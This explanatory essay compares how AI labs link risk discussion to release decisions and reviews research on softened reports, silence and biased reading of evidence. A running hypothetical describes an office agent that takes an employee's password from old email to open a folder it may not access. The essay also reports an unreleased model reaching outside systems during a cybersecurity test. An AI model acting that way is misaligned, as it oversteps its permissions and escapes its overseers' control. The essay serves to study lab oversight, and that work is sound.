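# Keeping open risk discussion apart from deployment decisions in AI labs

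## How does an AI lab decide to release a model, and where does risk discussion enter?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable AI models look for dangers in each new model before releasing it. They run automated tests, invite outside experts to attack the model, and ask their own engineers what could go wrong. Anthropic published a policy for acting on the findings in September 2023, and the other two named companies later published their own. Under these policies, a finding about risk can delay a release, change its terms or stop it.

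That link gives people a reason to look for dangers, since somebody will act on what they find, but it may also discourage them from looking hard. An engineer who names a new danger a week before a launch knows it will make work for colleagues and trouble for managers. One possible remedy is to separate the discussion of risk from the decision to deploy, whether by time, people, written record or consequence. The drawback is that a warning protects nobody if it never reaches the people who decide. How much a lab could gain or lose by separation depends on how closely it joins the two now.

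### From a worry to a release

In a hypothetical case, a lab is building an office agent, an AI system that reads a company's files and email and carries out tasks on its own. A tester asks it to update a spreadsheet in a folder the agent has no permission to open. The agent searches old email, finds an employee's password and uses it. The tester has seen this happen twice in about three hundred sessions.

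Risk identification is the open search for ways a system could cause harm, before anyone judges how likely or acceptable those harms are. The tester identifies a risk by writing down that the agent looks for passwords. A colleague identifies another by adding that a stranger could steer the agent by planting a stolen password in an email. Neither of them needs proof to raise a risk. Risk assessment is the judgement of how likely and severe an identified harm is. Here the lab might run ten thousand sessions, count how often the agent looks for passwords, and work out what it could reach with one it found.

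Risk acceptance is the decision that the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead, or worth taking anyway. An executive might decide that a filter that catches nine attempts in ten is good enough for now. The deployment decision is the choice of whether to put the model into use, either among the company's own staff (internal deployment) or with customers (external deployment). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment broadly to include both releasing a system to certain users and applying it to certain real-world tasks, each of which can happen to many degrees. The office agent could go to fifty employees, then to the whole company, then to paying customers, with a decision at each step.

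People identify risks best when they are free to guess, but they need evidence to assess them. Deciding whether to accept a risk takes a judgement that no test can supply, because somebody has to weigh a small chance of harm against the product's usefulness and revenue. In a busy company, people easily mix up these activities. A tester who waits for better proof before reporting the two sightings has privately assessed the risk, and perhaps accepted it too, without being asked to do either.

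### OpenAI: a group that advises and an executive who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It applies to three areas of ability, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research. Each area has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical", at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help.

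OpenAI's framework applies when the company plans to release any frontier model externally, or to deploy an agent only internally if it represents a substantial advance in capability. Evaluators run automated tests with warning levels that OpenAI set in advance. They put the scores into a Capabilities Report, together with "any noteworthy observations that should affect interpretation of the results", and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The tester's two sightings could be included in this report as an observation. The group then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a deeper investigation, which may involve human experts and outside evaluators.

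If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list how severe harm could occur in the planned deployment, match each possibility to a safeguard, give evidence of how well it works, and estimate the remaining risk. For a model that might misbehave, such as the office agent, they could argue that it follows instructions reliably, that human and automated monitors would catch misbehavior, or that it lacks the access it would need to do serious damage. OpenAI handles lesser harms, such as a leaked payroll file, outside this procedure.

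OpenAI considers safeguards sufficient if they address all "plausible known" routes to the harm. Naming a route adds work before launch, because only named routes need safeguards and evidence. The quality of that whole report therefore depends on the list of routes at its start. Identifying those routes is the step with the least formal structure and the one where a hesitant tester can most easily leave something out.

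Based on the two reports, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment, request more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose other conditions. OpenAI asks the group to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The group also considers what other companies have already released. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's.

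The group assesses risk and advises, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk and whether to deploy. OpenAI therefore separates assessing risk from accepting it, though the same leadership that accepts the risk also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation; OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the executives and can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

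This is the 2025 text of the *Preparedness Framework*. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance document for Californian and European law, which described the framework as still the foundation. In August, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a cybersecurity test, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its safety rules.

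### Safety cases and reviews at each stage

One result of that rethinking is a new interest in safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to safety-critical industries, where it long predates AI. For the office agent, the top claim might be that staff can use it without serious harm to the company. Narrower claims would support that one, for instance that the agent cannot use a password nobody gave it, and tests would support each narrower claim.

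In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that frontier runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, should continue only with structured safety documentation. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and conceded that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unplanned behaviour.

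A safety case fits awkwardly with open discussion because its author starts from the conclusion that the system is safe enough and has to support it. A half-formed worry doesn't fit well unless somebody turns it into an objection to a particular claim. But the format makes such an objection hard to ignore. If the tester can show that the claim about passwords is false, any reader can see that everything depending on that claim fails too.

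In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gave a fuller account of the route from training to release. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported the details in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee, now described as a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees them.

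During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Internal deployment ends that isolation by letting employees use the model for real work, where it can access the internet, the company's chat system and its source code. OpenAI treats this as a large change in risk. Before internal deployment, staff test whether the model gets around restrictions and replay records of past coding work to see how it behaves. When deciding on external release, OpenAI considers what employees observed, reviews the alerts its monitors raised during internal use and, for the most capable models, brings in outside testers.

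Under this arrangement, an employee who sees the office agent use someone else's password is supplying evidence for a release decision, even outside a formal risk discussion. Such evidence can be more useful than formal tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a limited group of staff a model built to work for long periods. The staff encountered failures that the pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited use. OpenAI had to keep identifying risks after its first deployment decision, and it could do so only because that decision was easy to reverse.

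OpenAI's formal commitments on internal use are narrower than this practice. The governance document from May applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates the timing of risk discussion and deployment decisions more than OpenAI's framework does. Anthropic (2026) completely rewrote the policy in February 2026 as version 3.0, which introduced the Risk Report, and has revised it several times since. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, quantifying risk across all the models it has deployed. Experts inside the company draft the report, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then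 rule on the report, as they do on deployment plans.

Risk Reports and launches follow separate schedules, so a model is sometimes released before the next report. Some releases require a separate analysis of the new model, and version 3.3, in May 2026, refined the rules for these off-cycle updates. Suppose the office agent is due out in June and the next report in August. If the new model is different enough to require its own analysis, the tester's note comes up during the launch, much as it would at OpenAI. If not, colleagues can argue about it in August, when no release depends on the answer, but customers may already have been using the agent for two months.

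Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, from April 2026, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, request an external review of a Risk Report. The Trust must also approve the company's choice of reviewers, and Anthropic has to brief it regularly. This gives the assessment a second reader who is not responsible for the launch, but the two executives still decide whether to accept the risk.

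*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes the central provision of Google DeepMind's safety policy. When a model reaches an "alert threshold", a test result that signals a dangerous ability, staff draw up a response plan, which corporate bodies then review and approve. The policy gives as examples the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the company's Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. At least one of these belongs to the parent company, so approval can come from outside the laboratory that built the model. The policy's wording, "such as" and "and/or", lets Google choose who reviews a given plan. Google may have changed the process since 2025.

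### Four ways of joining discussion to decision

A lab can link risk discussion to a deployment decision by holding both at the same time, assigning both to the same people, recording both in the same document, or attaching an automatic consequence to the discussion's findings. It can weaken one of these links without changing the others.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
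| Same time | Yes: reports and reviews come before each deployment or change of stage | Partly: Risk Reports follow a calendar, but some releases need their own analysis | Partly: a test result, not a launch date, starts the process |
| Same people | Partly: one group assesses and advises, leadership accepts the risk and decides | Yes, at the top: two executives rule on the assessment and on deployment | Partly: corporate councils approve the response plan |
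| Same document | Largely: the Safeguards Report runs from named dangers to remaining risk | Loosely: a Risk Report covers all deployed models | Largely: the response plan answers a particular warning |
| Automatic consequence | Strong: a High or Critical rating brings set requirements | Present, but less tied to a single rating than before 2026 | Present: an alert brings a plan and a review |

The labs differ most in when they discuss risk. OpenAI reviews models in stages, so people discuss a model's dangers while it is still isolated and easy to change. But the model must pass each review before it can move on, so a team is waiting for the result. Evaluating on a fixed schedule avoids this but creates its own deadlines. An early version of Anthropic's policy required it to repeat its evaluations every three months. Anthropic once finished three days late, and then lengthened the interval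 to six months to avoid rushed, poorer testing.

No lab fully separates the people who discuss risk from the people who decide on releases. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group doesn't make the decision, but it writes for an executive who can ignore its advice. The group also settles disagreements over whether to publish an incident, as 日本時事新聞 reported. At Anthropic, people with no stake in a launch can draft and critique a Risk Report, but they still know who will read it and what else those readers have to decide.

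The automatic consequences of a risk finding deserve the most attention, because they can delay or restrict a lab's work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, rated a model Critical in cybersecurity for the first time, which meant stronger safeguards. Under the company's 2025 framework, a Critical rating also means halting further development until OpenAI has specified what adequate safeguards would be. Such rules exist to stop executives from explaining away a bad result. But the rating itself is still open to argument, because OpenAI bases it on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence as well as on test scores. Anyone who wants to avoid the consequences therefore has a reason to dispute the finding.

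In February 2026, Anthropic's policy required a formal case about the dangers of misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their makers did not intend, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model reached the threshold, and it published the Opus 4.6 report the same day. When a lab writes the report either way, the threshold decision has fewer consequences, and staff have less reason to skew it.

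### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

Who should identify a model's risks became a public argument in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. On 11 July, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the departing head of safety. The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the story.

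OpenAI denied it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW on 18 August. The spokesperson added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. TNW printed the denial above its article and admitted that it should have sought comment before publishing. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report. Both sides accept that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but they disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists in any meaningful sense.

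There is a respectable case for placing risk specialists in product teams. TNW pointed out that a central risk team can end up filing warnings without acting on them, and that its members are rarely the people closest to the models. For example, the person who saw the office agent take a password works on that agent. A specialist at the next desk would hear about it that afternoon and could check the logs, while a central team might only read about it in a report weeks later. TNW noted that many security organisations have moved their staff into product teams for this reason.

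The same closeness makes the specialist subject to the launch schedule. It also splits the evidence, so a danger that involves both hacking and AI doing its own research may look tolerable to each specialist who sees half of it. If the specialists report to a head of safety, as OpenAI says they do, a product manager has less influence over what they write, but this protection is weaker if the head of safety reports to an executive who also runs research. TNW argued that under the older structure, outsiders could at least point to a named team responsible for the judgement. In early August OpenAI did slow the development of its next model because of the model's hacking ability, so someone there still had the power to do so, but the company had not said who when TNW published its article.

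## Why might a pending launch change what people notice and say about risk?

A risk specialist who works inside a product team hears about problems the day they appear, but also hears every day how much the team wants to ship. Economists and psychologists have studied four ways a coming decision can distort what the decision-maker learns. An adviser may soften what he knows, withhold it, misread the evidence without noticing, or bring a sound warning to a meeting where people mostly discuss other things. Hardly any of this research comes from technology companies, and many of the experiments used students choosing between restaurants or job candidates, so applying it to expert staff requires some care.

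### Softened reports

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed adviser and a decider who want slightly different things. The adviser knows a number that the decider cannot see. He can send her any message without penalty, and she cannot check it. She then takes an action that affects them both. Both know how their interests differ. Economists call this kind of exchange "cheap talk".

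Suppose a new model's risk is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The decider wants her safeguards to match the expected risk. The analyst wants a smooth launch, so he would like her to act as if the risk were 0.1 lower than it is. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the risk level she acts on and the level that person wanted her to act on.

If the decision-maker believed every figure, an analyst who found a risk of 0.6 would report 0.5. She could foresee this and add 0.1 back, but then he would have a reason to report 0.4. Whatever correction she applies, he would prefer to report a slightly lower figure, so she can't rely on precise figures.

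A vaguer report can survive. Let the analyst say only "lower" or "higher", with the dividing line at some level *a*. When the decider hears "lower", she knows the risk lies between 0 and *a*, and acts on the average, *a*/2. When she hears "higher", she acts on (1 + *a*)/2. The line stays put only if an analyst whose finding falls exactly on it does not care which word he uses. He wants her to act on *a* − 0.1, so that value must lie halfway between her two possible actions:

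*a* − 0.1 = ½ × [*a*/2 + (1 + *a*)/2] = *a*/2 + 0.25

This gives *a* = 0.7, so "lower" means an average risk of 0.35 and "higher" means 0.85. An analyst who finds a risk of 0.65 wants her to act on 0.55, which is nearer to 0.35 than to 0.85, so he says "lower". He would also say "lower" if he found a risk of 0.05, which means he gives the same report for a nearly harmless model as for a fairly dangerous one.

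With a bias of 0.1, the analyst can use at most two messages. The same condition makes each interval shorter than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4, so for three intervals to add up to 1, the top one would need a negative length. If the bias rises to 0.25, each interval has to be shorter than the one below it by 1, which rules out even a second interval. The decider then learns nothing and acts on 0.5 whatever the analyst tells her. At a bias of 0.05 he can use up to three messages, and at 0.01 up to seven. This is an instance of Crawford and Sobel's broader result that people with closer interests can tell each other more.

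The decider in this example allows for the analyst's bias, so on average she is neither too relaxed nor too strict, but she loses detail. Her expected squared error is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if she had no report and zero if she had the exact number. The analyst's own expected loss is about 0.041, and it would be only 0.010 if he could commit beforehand to reporting the exact number. An analyst in this position should therefore welcome a rule, set before anyone runs the tests, that the raw scores go straight to the decider.

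Reports can also convey less than the arithmetic allows. Lecture slides from Columbia University give a general theorem that if some number of messages can survive, so can any smaller number, including one. In a lab where managers expect nothing useful from risk reports, analysts have no reason to make them useful, and the managers turn out to be right. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel's paper, found mistakes in the original proof and supplied a correct one, so the theorem stands.

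The bias can also run the other way, since a safety researcher may want more caution than the chief executive does. If he wants her to act as if the risk were 0.1 higher, the line moves to 0.3, and the two messages mean 0.15 and 0.65. His "higher" now covers everything from a modest worry to a near-certain disaster, so she has good reason to discount it. Replacing an analyst who loves the product with one who distrusts it therefore does not restore the missing detail.

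The model assumes that nobody can check the message, which is only partly true in a real lab. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with models in which the decider can verify information, so an adviser can withhold it but cannot lie. When the office agent used an employee's password, anyone could open the session logs, but a decider can't verify the tester's hunch this way that the agent would do it more often on a customer's messier files. Risk identification consists largely of such hunches, so it is more exposed to softening than later measurement.

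The incentive can also affect what people look for. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018) extends the theory to an adviser for whom learning takes effort and who can choose to learn less. He passes on everything he knows, because he saves effort by never finding out details he would withhold. For example, an analyst who will only ever report "lower" or "higher" has little reason to run the ten thousand test sessions that would give an exact rate, so an investigator who later searched his files would find no suppressed findings.

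### Silence

An adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model always says something, but real people can also say nothing, and they do so more readily when the news is bad. Psychologists call this the "mum effect", from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages", a phrase that Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser introduced in 1970. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they designed their experiment to test whether bad news alone was enough to hold people back. To rule out other obvious explanations, they made sure the messenger had no particular history with the recipient, no expected future role in the recipient's life, and no obvious reward or punishment for delivering the message.

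*Breaking Good and Bad News* (2010) describes people's reluctance to pass on bad news as robust, but the effect has limits. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, as if they had been lost. Each card carried news that was good or bad for the addressee, and either important or trivial. People who found the cards sent back more of those with good news, but only when the news was important, and the pattern did not appear in Madrid. The exception for trivial news is not very reassuring for a lab, because news that could stop a launch is important by definition.

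What a lab can do to get people to speak up depends on why they keep quiet. If they fear blame, the lab can promise not to blame them. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* reports an experiment in which 309 participants had good or bad news for someone who contacted them in person, by text message or by email. They were more reluctant to share bad news than good, whichever way the recipient had contacted them. This pattern fitted a private fear of distressing the recipient better than a concern for how the messenger would look, which earlier work had stressed. A tester who likes the engineers and knows they have worked weekends for a June release might therefore keep quiet about two odd observations out of kindness, and a promise of no punishment would not remove that motive.

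The information-systems researchers Mark Keil, Jeff Smith and their colleagues studied the mum effect in troubled software projects, asking why staff who can see a project failing do not tell the managers who could stop it. That setting resembles an AI lab. The recipient has put money and reputation into the product, and the messenger has to go on working there afterwards. The messenger also has an excuse to stay silent, since early evidence is nearly always thin. Someone who has seen a problem in two of three hundred sessions can decide to wait for more data, and the product may launch before that data arrives.

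### Biased reading of evidence

A tester who is willing to speak up may still have nothing alarming to report, because he has already interpreted the evidence in the product's favour. Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996), in *The distortion of information during decisions*, showed that this happens before people have decided anything. In one of their tasks, participants compared two restaurants and rated each new piece of information as it arrived, while a control group rated the same information without an emerging favourite. The people who were deciding skewed their ratings towards whichever restaurant was ahead. They did so both when the experimenters had given one option a head start and when a preference developed as they read. Both kinds of distortion were larger than the familiar kind that follows a choice, when people persuade themselves that they like what they picked. *Predecisional distortion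 of product information* reports that distortion before a choice is roughly double the distortion after it.

A launch decision is usually a yes-or-no choice about one model, with no rival option. *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option* (Bond, Carlson and colleagues, 2007) tested this kind of choice. The 118 participants, all undergraduates, imagined deciding whether to spend a $150 gift on a handheld computer. They all read the same six pages about it, but some began with good news, its many functions, and others with bad news, its price of about $199. The researchers had checked beforehand that four of the pages were neutral. Participants who began with the good news rated those four pages 6.06 on average on a nine-point scale, against 4.86 for those who began with the bad. At the end, 48 per cent of the first group chose to buy the computer, against 22 per cent of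 the second.

If people's reading of neutral facts about an electronic gadget can shift this much, their reading of an ambiguous log from a model that everyone expects to ship may shift too. DeKay (2015) reviewed the wider literature in *Predecisional Information Distortion* and reported that changing the order of the information typically moves the share of people choosing an option by 20 to 30 percentage points. Paying people for accuracy does not remove the bias, nor does giving them precise numbers. In studies of responses to a warning that a dam may fail, participants sometimes distorted their view of the outcomes so much that one option seemed better however likely the failure was.

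Roles have a similar effect. DeKay describes an experiment by Engel and Glöckner, who assigned people to act as prosecutor or defence counsel and then paid them to predict the verdict correctly. The assigned role changed their predictions by changing how they read the evidence, not which evidence they looked at, although the task required everyone to read every item at least once. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* reports a similar pattern in three studies, where people who had not yet chosen sought a balance of favourable and unfavourable information but then judged what they found in favour of their preference. These results are in tension with the economists' prediction that a biased adviser will stop looking. The results and the prediction may both be correct, because an adviser who expects to withhold a finding has a motive for not looking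 that a person choosing for himself lacks. But a lab that checks only whether its staff ran a fair set of tests would miss bias in how they interpreted the results.

People cannot tell how much they distort new information to fit the option they already favor. Russo (2018) recounts in *Bayesian Revision vs. Information Distortion* that when researchers explained the bias to participants who had just made a decision, the participants' guesses about their own distortion bore almost no relation to the measured amount. He traces the bias to a wish for new facts to agree with existing beliefs. The more committed people are to the leading option, the more they distort. Asking an engineer to be honest about the office agent therefore does little good if he already believes in it, because his honest view will already be distorted.

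The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer draws a related distinction between deliberating, which is weighing whether to pursue a goal, and implementing, which is planning how to achieve a goal already chosen. He argues that people consider the arguments for and against a goal more evenly while deliberating, but concentrate on how to succeed and view the goal more favorably while implementing. A team with a launch date is mostly implementing, even if the formal decision is still to come.

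Russo describes laboratory experiments by Carlson and Pearo in which people learned a piece of information before the choice began, outside the context of any decision. When the same information came up during the choice, the distortion fell almost to zero. OpenAI similarly sets warning levels before it runs its automated tests. A team could do the same for observations by agreeing, before it has a model to defend, how serious it would be if an agent used a password nobody gave it.

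Removing the choice may not help if people still form a view of the product as they go. Bond and colleagues gave 54 undergraduates the files of four scholarship applicants. Half of the students had to award or deny each scholarship, and the other half only rated each applicant's merit. The first group distorted the evidence towards their first impression by an average of 1.13 points and the second by 1.42, a difference too small to mean much in a sample of that size. The rating scale still ran from denying to awarding a scholarship, so the raters were not entirely removed from the decision. Even so, telling a risk team that it only assesses while somebody else decides may not make its members read the evidence more neutrally.

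### What a meeting leaves out

Suppose four people meet to discuss the office agent. All four have seen the strong test results and the positive comments from early users. Only the tester knows about the password. An engineer knows that the monitoring software misses some email attachments, a salesperson knows that the first customer keeps its payroll in the same folders, and a security specialist knows how slowly that customer resets stolen passwords. No single one of these facts would stop a launch, but together they might if they all came up in the meeting.

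Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, built an experiment on this structure. Students at Miami University in Ohio met in groups of four to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student president. Candidate A was designed to be the best, with eight good points against four each for B and C. Each had four bad points. In some groups, every member read all of this information. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, and all four of B's good points but at most two of his bad ones. Together, the four members still had all the information about every candidate.

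Of the 18 groups whose members had all read everything, 83 per cent chose A, compared with only 18 per cent of the 38 groups whose members each held different facts. Warning all the participants that their colleagues might hold different information made little difference. In the groups steered towards B, discussion raised support for B from 61 to 75 per cent of members and lowered support for A from 25 to 20 per cent. After the meeting, members remembered more of the winner's good points than they had before it, though most of them had already known those points.

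Stasser and Titus explain this mostly by how many people know each fact. A fact that four people know has four chances of coming up, compared with one for a fact that only one person knows. People also argue for what they already prefer, so they tend to mention facts on that side. Both can happen even when nobody fears a boss or cares about a launch. Psychologists call this kind of problem a "hidden profile" because the group can find the best answer only by combining what its members know. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 such studies by Lu and colleagues, who found groups eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were spread among members than when everyone had them all. The basic finding has held up unusually well for social psychology of that period.

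Stasser and Titus also predicted, wrongly, that disagreement would help. They divided some groups between supporters of B and C in the hope that the argument would bring out the case for A, but it did not. Seven groups with scattered facts chose A, and all of them had at least two members who favoured him from the start. Russo reports a result that seems to contradict this. In experiments by Boyle and colleagues, groups did not distort new information while their members held opposing positions, but distorted it more than individuals do once everybody leaned the same way. Both findings can hold, because disagreement can make people judge the evidence in front of them more fairly without prompting them to share anything new. People arguing about whether to launch in June or July may never mention the password.

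Such meetings usually begin with people saying which option they prefer. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, tested how this affects the choices people make. In three experiments, they gave some participants false information about which option their fellow members preferred, and told others nothing. Everyone then received the facts that the other members held. Participants who knew nothing of the others' preferences were more likely to find the best option. strategy+business' *Listen First, Comment Later* describes one version of the task, in which participants sat on an airline's hiring committee and chose one of four pilots. Those who heard opinions first remembered less of the new information, apparently because they had paid less attention to it. They chose worse even when one of the other members supported the right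 answer.

The fourth experiment used real conversation. As Jarrett (2010) reports in *Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences*, 180 students in 60 groups of three chose among three job candidates, and the groups that opened by announcing their favourites again did worse. Mojzisch told Jarrett that about nine in ten group discussions start that way. Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to testing separation within a single meeting, since the better groups exchanged facts before conclusions. A lab would struggle to do the same, because everyone at a company with a launch date knows what the leadership prefers before the meeting starts.

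### Do the results hold for experts?

Expertise offers limited protection against biased reading. In *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons*, both professions distorted information substantially, and only a little less in decisions from their own work than in other decisions. Auditors did it significantly less than salespeople, which suggests that training in professional skepticism may help somewhat. Telling participants that they would be accountable for their decisions reduced the distortion a little among salespeople but not among auditors, perhaps because auditors already work as if somebody will check. Russo's review reports the same bias in physicians, entrepreneurs and prospective jurors.

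The physicians only partly fit the pattern. DeKay notes that those in one study marked down the diagnosis they were turning against but barely inflated the one they favoured. Early information did not dominate their final judgements as it does in most experiments with students. Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016), in *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, had fifty family physicians think aloud while diagnosing, to check whether newer rating scales alter the distortion they are supposed to measure. The size of the effect in any one profession is therefore uncertain, and it would be a mistake to assume that the 20 or 30 points from student choices apply to a lab's safety staff.

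Groups of professionals miss scattered facts too. *Zoom and its Discontents* cites research in which clinical teams made more wrong diagnoses when the relevant facts were divided among their members. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) paid participants for finding the best candidate, but their groups still did worse than they would have done by guessing. The paper's analysis pointed to memory, because participants could share only what they remembered from their reading. AI staff have an advantage over these participants because they can bring their logs and notes to the meeting and come back the next week with anything they forgot.

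Status may make people more or less likely to share what only they know. According to *The Collective Preference for Shared Information*, experts, leaders and other high-status members raise such facts more often than their colleagues do, since they have less need to prove themselves by repeating what everybody accepts. A famous safety researcher would probably mention the password, but a contractor in her second month might not, even though she is at least as likely to have run the test sessions.

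The experiments were also designed in a way that exaggerates these distortions. Stasser and Titus distributed the facts so that each person's share favored the wrong choice. In a real lab, what one person privately knows will often agree with what everybody knows, so a discussion that leaves it out does no damage. Bond and colleagues used neutral pages that readers could interpret either way, but if a model fails every test, nobody can interpret the results as favorable. The distortions should matter most for ambiguous or early findings, where a lab depends most on people volunteering what they half suspect.

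However, launches put people under pressures that no experiment can ethically reproduce. A student who picks the wrong pilot loses nothing, while an engineer at an AI company may hold shares whose value depends on the release and may have spent two years on the product. It is therefore hard to say whether the student experiments overstate or understate the problem. They are better evidence that these mechanisms exist than of how strong they are at OpenAI or Anthropic.

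### What separation could reach

Ensuring that a risk finding doesn't delay the analyst's own project or cost him his bonus should bring his interests closer to the decision-maker's, which in Crawford and Sobel's model allows him to report in more detail. Holding the discussion earlier would not do this by itself, because the analyst has the same reason to soften a March report if the same executive will read it when she decides in June. The surest way to remove that reason is to give the report no influence on the decision, but then the executive gains nothing from its honesty.

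Changing when people judge findings and share facts does more to reduce mistakes made in good faith. If staff judge how serious a type of finding would be before they favour an outcome, their preference can distort less of the assessment later. If a group collects every member's facts in writing before anyone gives an opinion, the tester's password is more likely to be discussed. Neither step requires the lab to weaken the link between a finding and its consequences. A lab could do both within its current procedures, though it would need some extra hours and a meeting chair who insists on the order.

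If people are keeping quiet about risks, it probably helps most to have them report to someone who isn't involved in the launch decision. Psychologists have found that people pass bad news to uninvolved third parties more readily than to the person it concerns, so a tester might tell someone outside the launch team about a problem but not tell the product manager. Survey methods that hide individual answers address the same reluctance. But someone must eventually tell the product manager, and that person will feel some of the same discomfort.

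Even with all of these arrangements in place, people would still have a general wish for the product to succeed. That wish comes from pride, shares, loyalty to colleagues and often a sincere belief that the model will do good, none of which depends on who chairs a meeting or when it happens. Russo gives the example of drug company executives deciding whether to pay for an expensive development programme. The only credible judges of the drug's chances are the scientists who discovered it, and they are often committed to its success. An AI lab has the same difficulty with the engineers who built the model, because people less attached to it are likely to know less about how it behaves.

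## What happened at AI labs when risk findings met a launch decision?

Experiments can show that an upcoming decision affects what people notice and say, but only the labs' own history can show whether this has mattered there. That history is short, and most of it comes from anonymous staff or company announcements. The problem also varies from case to case. Staff may have softened a finding because of its likely consequences, executives may have heard a concern and launched anyway, or the launch date may have left testers no time to investigate. Separating risk discussion from deployment decisions mainly addresses the first problem. It doesn't give testers more time, and it could make concerns easier to overrule.

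### Pressure at Anthropic's thresholds

Holden Karnofsky gives the most direct testimony. In 2023 he worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its version. When Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026, he described the company's risk assessment under the old rules as "subject to distortive pressures" in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026).

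The pressure came from two thresholds that Anthropic expected to face soon, one for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the other for AI systems that do AI research. Staff generally understood the old policy to mean that a model at either threshold would need protection against theft by state-backed attackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years.

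If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of these lines, its policy would therefore require it to stop or slow down alone. Karnofsky thought this could damage the company extremely and bring the public little visible benefit, because he expected some competitors to treat the pause as an opportunity. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the abilities in question and that the safeguards were on track.

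Karnofsky does not describe any case where the pressure changed a finding. "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls," he writes. He was close to those calls, so his view carries some weight. But he also describes a "grey zone" in which a lab can't make a good case that a risk is low and can't convince others that it is high. In that zone, staff could choose the more convenient verdict every time without ever being unreasonable. They might not notice the pattern, since participants in the experiments that Russo reviewed could hardly estimate their own distortion.

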